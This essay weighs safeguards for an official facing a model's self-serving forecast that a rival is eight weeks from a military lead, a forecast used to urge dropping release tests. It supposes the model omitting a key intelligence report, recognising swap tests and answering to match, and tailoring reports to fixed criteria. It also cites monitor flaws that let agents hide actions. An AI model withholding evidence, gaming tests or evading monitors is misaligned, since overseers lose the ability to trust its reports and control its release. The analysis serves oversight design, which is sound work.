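Suppose a model under review forecasts that a foreign rival will gain a decisive military lead within eight weeks unless the official approves the model's release. Six weeks of release tests remain, and the developer cites the forecast in asking the official to drop them. The eight-week figure is based on an estimate that the rival has 120,000 chips working on a military system, but the model left out an intelligence report that a third of those chips have no power. With 80,000 chips, the same work would take 12 weeks, which leaves time for the tests.

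The official doesn't know about the missing report, which the model may have overlooked or left out to speed up its own release. The rival might also be eight weeks away for a reason nobody has spotted, so a safeguard that only ever produces delay isn't a good one.

### Recording every use of the model

The easiest safeguard is to record in the decision file every use of the model or its siblings, including who asked, which version answered, and which figures in the file came from the answer. The official in this case might find the same figure, eight weeks, in the model's report, a letter from the developer and a memo from the defence ministry. The record could show that the developer took the figure from the model and the ministry took it from the developer, so all three documents rely on a single source.

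Logging AI use takes little effort if the office's software does it automatically. If staff have to remember to log it, they will probably list the big report and forget the summaries and redrafted paragraphs. An office's own log also can't cover AI use at the developer or in an allied government. Officials who see "prepared with AI assistance" at the foot of every page will soon stop noticing it, so the office should attach the record to each figure rather than to the whole document.

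Disclosure doesn't correct anything. The official now knows where the eight weeks came from, but the figure is still wrong.

### Leaving the model out of the urgency judgement

Under a stricter rule, neither the model nor its siblings may contribute to the urgency judgement. Analysts estimate the rival's progress without them, and the official treats the model's report as a claim by the developer. The rule protects the official against deliberate slant, flattery and faults that the siblings share, even if nobody detects them.

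The team could still arrive at eight weeks by a wrong route of its own, though not because the model is misaligned.

The rule is hard to enforce. The developer has to disclose which models are siblings, because a sibling running the ministry's search tool would influence which intelligence reports the analysts read first. People who have already read the model's report can't forget its figure of eight. The office therefore needs a team that works without the model all year, before any alarm, and the main cost is paying for that slower work.

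### If the model is the best analyst available

Excluding the model could be a deadlier mistake than relying on it. Suppose the model is far better than any human team at combining satellite pictures, intercepted messages and shipping records. Imagine 100 decisions like this one, and that in 20 of them the rival really is about to take a decisive lead. The human team recognises 10 of these emergencies, while an aligned model would recognise 18. An office that ignores the model misses eight emergencies it could have caught, any one of which could be a catastrophe. That number would grow as the model improved.

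Pointing out that the model might be misaligned doesn't fully answer the argument for listening to it, because an official who thinks misalignment is unlikely may still expect listening to save more lives.

A better safeguard is to use the model to find evidence but not to give the verdict. The model might tell analysts that a new substation is feeding the rival's data centre, and give them its coordinates and the date of a satellite picture, so that they can check the picture themselves. A report of urgency favours release only if a real danger would produce it more often than misalignment would. A substation that the analysts have confirmed easily meets that condition, because a misaligned model in an American office can't build one abroad. Police use anonymous tips in much the same way, to decide where to search, and then rely in court on what they found.

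If the model's leads allow analysts to confirm six of the eight extra emergencies, the official who refuses its verdict misses two instead of eight, which is still a serious loss. Some of the model's skill may lie in weighing thousands of small signs, none of which would convince anyone alone, and the official loses the benefit of that skill. However, a long record of accurate forecasts shows only that the model can judge a rival's progress, not that it will report its judgement faithfully when its own release depends on the answer.

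Leads from the model can also be misleading, since it could mention the substation but leave out the chips without power. Analysts can ask it for evidence that the rival is further away, and search the original sources without its help. These checks may not be enough with a very capable model, which could find true facts that support one side faster than people could find the rest.

### Separate bodies for urgency and safety

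One body can judge how dangerous delay would be while another judges whether the model is safe. Each puts its findings in writing before seeing the other's file, and the official then combines both sets of findings.

Keeping testers from hearing the claim that the country has eight weeks would stop the error about the chips from affecting the safety judgement, though it wouldn't catch the error itself. Testers who have heard the claim may decide that an odd result is probably harmless. Otherwise they will record the result as odd, and the official can decide later whether to accept the risk.

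The arrangement is slower, needs more staff and leaves the hardest step to the official, who reads both files and still feels the pressure. It also fails if the two bodies use the same assistant, since the model could then influence both. News of a national emergency is hard to keep from anyone for six weeks. Separation inside the government also doesn't help if the developer's staff were in a hurry when they produced the test data, as they were at Boeing.

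### Rebuilding the analysis from raw sources

The most direct way to find the missing report is for analysts to work out their own date from the original intercepts, pictures and shipping records, without relying on the model's selection of evidence. If they search the files on the rival's data centres, they have a good chance of finding the report on the power supply and arriving at 12 weeks. They would also catch an invented source or a misread number.

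If four analysts need two weeks for this, they use up a quarter of the time left by the model's estimate. They can save some of that time by first asking which inputs matter most. Here the date depends heavily on the number of working chips, so checking that number would be more useful than checking 50 background facts.

When there is enough raw material to review, people start handing the analysis back to AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and another non-profit had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents when they investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The researchers considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important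 details. In a release decision, such agents might also be closely related to the model under review, which would be a further problem.

Rebuilding also can't reveal a forgery if the model or someone else has tampered with the raw sources. Analysts may check every input and still not understand how a much more capable model gets from those inputs to a date.

### An opposing brief or a debate between models

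An official can ask someone to write the best possible case that the rival is more than eight weeks away. The writer only has to find a weak step in the forecast, not produce a better one, and the assumption that all 120,000 chips are running is an obvious place to look. The brief might take one person a few days. It fails if the writer lacks access to the secret files, or if everyone treats it as a formality.

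*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models argue opposite sides of a question, responding to each other in turn, while a person judges which was more truthful and useful. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who couldn't assess the whole analysis could still settle the one point that decides the debate. In theory, if both models debate perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions than by checking a single argument.

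The main experiment in "AI safety via debate" was far simpler than a threat analysis. An image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them. The pixels themselves were not in dispute, but debaters discussing a secret programme can disagree about the facts, and the judge may be unable to check them.

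Marie Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. The model must have learned to debate well, debating well must make it mostly honest, it must stay that way after deployment, and the work it does must tolerate occasional errors. The last condition is the hardest to meet here, because one wrong answer can decide whether a model is released, while a few wrong answers among the thousands an assistant gives researchers may do little harm.

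Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) described another weakness, in which a dishonest debater hides a false step in a long argument, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the step. If both debaters are copies of the model under review, both may be biased toward release and fail to mention the power supply, so the opponent should be a person or an unrelated model.

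### The same file with a rival's model as the candidate

A swap test uses a single intelligence file to check whether the model's urgency is self-serving. Staff give the whole file to fresh copies of the model, tell half of them that the decision concerns a competing developer's model, and ask every copy how many weeks the foreign rival needs. If the copies answered eight weeks when their own release was at stake and 12 when a competitor's was, that would reveal a slant. Staff should not ask whether release would help, because one model might really be more useful to the armed forces than another.

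The test might take an afternoon. It would expose a model that hides the power report to help itself, but not one that carelessly overlooks it, because that model would do so in both versions. It would also miss a general enthusiasm for releasing AI quickly, which would shorten both estimates equally.

A model that recognises the test can defeat it. If the file describes the candidate's abilities in detail, the model may notice that they match its own and not those of the model named on the cover. It can then answer "eight weeks" in both versions. In ordinary use, urging a competitor's release would work against its interests, but nobody acts on the answer in a test, so the model loses nothing by pretending.

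Even occasional recognition of the test makes the comparison less reliable. Suppose the model shortens its estimate by four weeks to help itself, but answers honestly in the 80 per cent of runs in which it suspects a test. The average gap between the two versions falls from four weeks to 0.8. If answers otherwise vary by about three weeks from run to run, 100 runs of each version would easily reveal a four-week gap but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.8 weeks from chance. The only clue left for staff would be that the repeated runs under the model's own name averaged about 11 weeks, while the original report gave eight. A cleverer model would remove that clue by repeating eight weeks every time.

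Models can already recognise some tests, as the blackmail experiments showed, and this makes good results hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that made o3 less likely to withhold or distort relevant information, as the model under review may have done with the power report. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

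A large gap in a swap test is good evidence of slant, but finding no gap is only weak evidence of honesty.

### Armstrong's counterfactual oracle

The eight-week warning could also help cause what it predicts, like Agent-5's warning of Chinese weapons in *AI 2027*. A model whose only goal is accuracy might therefore choose an alarming forecast because issuing it would make it come true.

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) describes the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI designed to have no incentive to use its answers to change events. After the system answers, a random process occasionally seals the answer so that nobody reads it, and the system later earns a reward based on how accurate the sealed answer was. When somebody does read an answer, the system gets the same fixed reward whatever it wrote. Its best strategy is therefore to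 give the answer that would be accurate if nobody ever saw it.

An official who consulted such an oracle would learn when the rival would be ready if the oracle gave no warning. That is a useful baseline, although events may differ once the official acts on it.

The design depends on the reward being the system's only goal. Developers train current models in other ways, and telling the model under review that its answer might stay sealed wouldn't change its goals. Building a real counterfactual oracle would mean training a new system, and officials couldn't use the sealed answers. If the office asked 400 practice questions and sealed 5 per cent of the answers, it would have only 20 results to score, and it would wait months for some of them.

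An office could still seal a random share of an existing model's forecasts and score them later. Because officials wouldn't see these forecasts until then, their reactions couldn't distort the record of accuracy. But the model might forecast shipping and factory output accurately and slant only the forecast that affects its own release.

### Urgency criteria fixed in advance

Officials can decide what counts as urgent before anyone raises an alarm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a standard risk management process in which an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage and later uses them to judge how significant a risk is.

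A rule for this office might allow shorter tests only if two sources that haven't used the model put the rival's breakthrough before a certain date, the remaining tests would end too late for a release to help, and no other available model could do the work. The eight-week report would fail this rule because only the model has supplied a date. The rule would also have made it harder for OpenBrain's leaders to replace one reason for haste with its opposite.

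The rule is easy to write but may be hard to stick to, because officials can't foresee every emergency. For example, the criteria might not cover a rival stealing the model's weights. The rule therefore needs to allow waivers, though too many would make it worthless. A named official would have to give written reasons for each one.

A model that has read the criteria can write to fit them. For example, if the limit is 60 days, it can report eight weeks (56 days), which is just inside the limit. Criteria that require a certain kind of evidence are harder to satisfy this way than criteria that require a certain number.

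### A limited release that expires

The official could approve a limited release. If the danger is military, 200 cleared engineers could use the model for 30 days while the tests continue, and permission would end unless the official renewed it. If the forecast put a rival eight weeks from a decisive lead, the rival should have passed some visible milestones by the end of the 30 days. If it hadn't, the case for renewal would be weaker.

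*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) puts an expiry date on each test result as well as on the permission. Each result applies to a particular configuration of the model, tools, permissions and safeguards. A change to one component invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. For instance, connecting the model to a weapons-planning database would cancel the results of tests run without that connection. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the method, but it would prevent an official from approving one system based on tests done on another.

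If the emergency is real and thousands of companies need the model, a small release may come too late to help them. It may also be less safe than its size suggests, because 200 military engineers could give a misaligned model more influence than 200,000 students could.

A promise to reverse a release is hard to keep, because no one can recall copied weights and after a month some teams may be unable to do their work without the model. The office could test for this dependence by switching the model off for a day before deciding on renewal. It should also check who wrote the case for renewal, since the engineers may well have asked the model to write it.

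### Outside evaluators with deep access

The remaining tests are supposed to show whether the model is trustworthy, and outside evaluators may discover things the developer's staff have missed. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one employee to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misalignment. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the two had access to the company's code, internal documents and the monitor's configuration details, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

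The terms were restrictive in other ways. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the pair had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

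In the eight-week case, the developer might argue that its monitor had watched the model for months and seen nothing wrong. With a finding like that, the official would know that the monitor might have missed a great deal. But the official would need the full report, because a reader of the summary couldn't tell whether a redaction concealed a trade secret or the most important weakness.

An earlier exercise at Anthropic had a similar form. METR (2026) gave the company a 26-page report, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. That exercise also revealed new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

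Some terms have since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three levels of access Anthropic now has for evaluators. At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. At the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. The third adds access similar to an employee's, which METR has had since October.

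OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security, and chooses which OpenAI employees Apollo's staff may speak to.

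| Arrangement | People and time | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two people, three weeks | Escorts; OpenAI devices that stayed on site | Broad summary; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over findings; METR can publicly question redactions |
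| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | OpenAI selects staff contacts and can withhold some information | Public reports, including the limits of the work |

Critics consider the November terms too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values interviews with employees because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised in September.

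Evaluators with good access may still lack independence, because developers choose them and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks for full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also asks that evaluators be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Anthropic's third level meets some of these conditions, but no level of access determines who appoints the evaluator. An official who wants the highest degree of independence would have to appoint and pay the evaluators, and make sure they don't rely on the model or related models for their analysis.

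Such evaluators are scarce, and developers worry that they will take secrets to competitors. They also have to be in place before a warning arrives, because a four-month evaluation that starts with eight weeks' warning will finish too late. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions, which is likely when the official has already decided that there is no time.

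Evaluators at the developer can tell the official whether the model tends to mislead people, but even ideal evaluators couldn't check the power report, because they have no special knowledge of a foreign data centre. Checking the eight-week figure requires people with access to the intelligence files.

### If the model is more capable than its reviewers

Safeguards hold up best against a very capable model when they don't depend on people out-arguing it or noticing that it is misleading them. The ranking below uses only that criterion, not how much each safeguard catches. An office whose analysts can still follow the model's reasoning would probably gain more from rebuilding the analysis than from some of the safeguards ranked above it.

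| Rank | Safeguard | Does it still work? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluding the model and its siblings from the urgency judgement | Yes, if nobody uses them indirectly | Nobody has to assess the model's arguments |
| 2 | Separate bodies for urgency and safety | Mostly | The safety testers don't hear the case for haste, but the official does |
| 3 | Urgency criteria fixed in advance | Mostly | The model can tailor its report, but can't easily supply independent sources |
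| 4 | Recording every use of the model | Mostly, with automatic logs | The log shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true |
| 5 | Rebuilding the analysis from raw sources | Partly | People can check the facts, but may not follow the inference |
| 6 | Limited, reversible, expiring release | Partly | The end date holds only if users can give the model up |
| 7 | Outside evaluators with deep access | Partly | Records and interviews remain useful, but the model may recognise tests |
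| 8 | Opposing brief or AI debate | Unproven | Debate aims to help weaker judges, but false steps may stay hidden |
| 9 | Counterfactual oracle | Unproven | It works only if training gives the system the intended aim |
| 10 | Swap tests | Probably not | The model can recognise the test and give matching answers |
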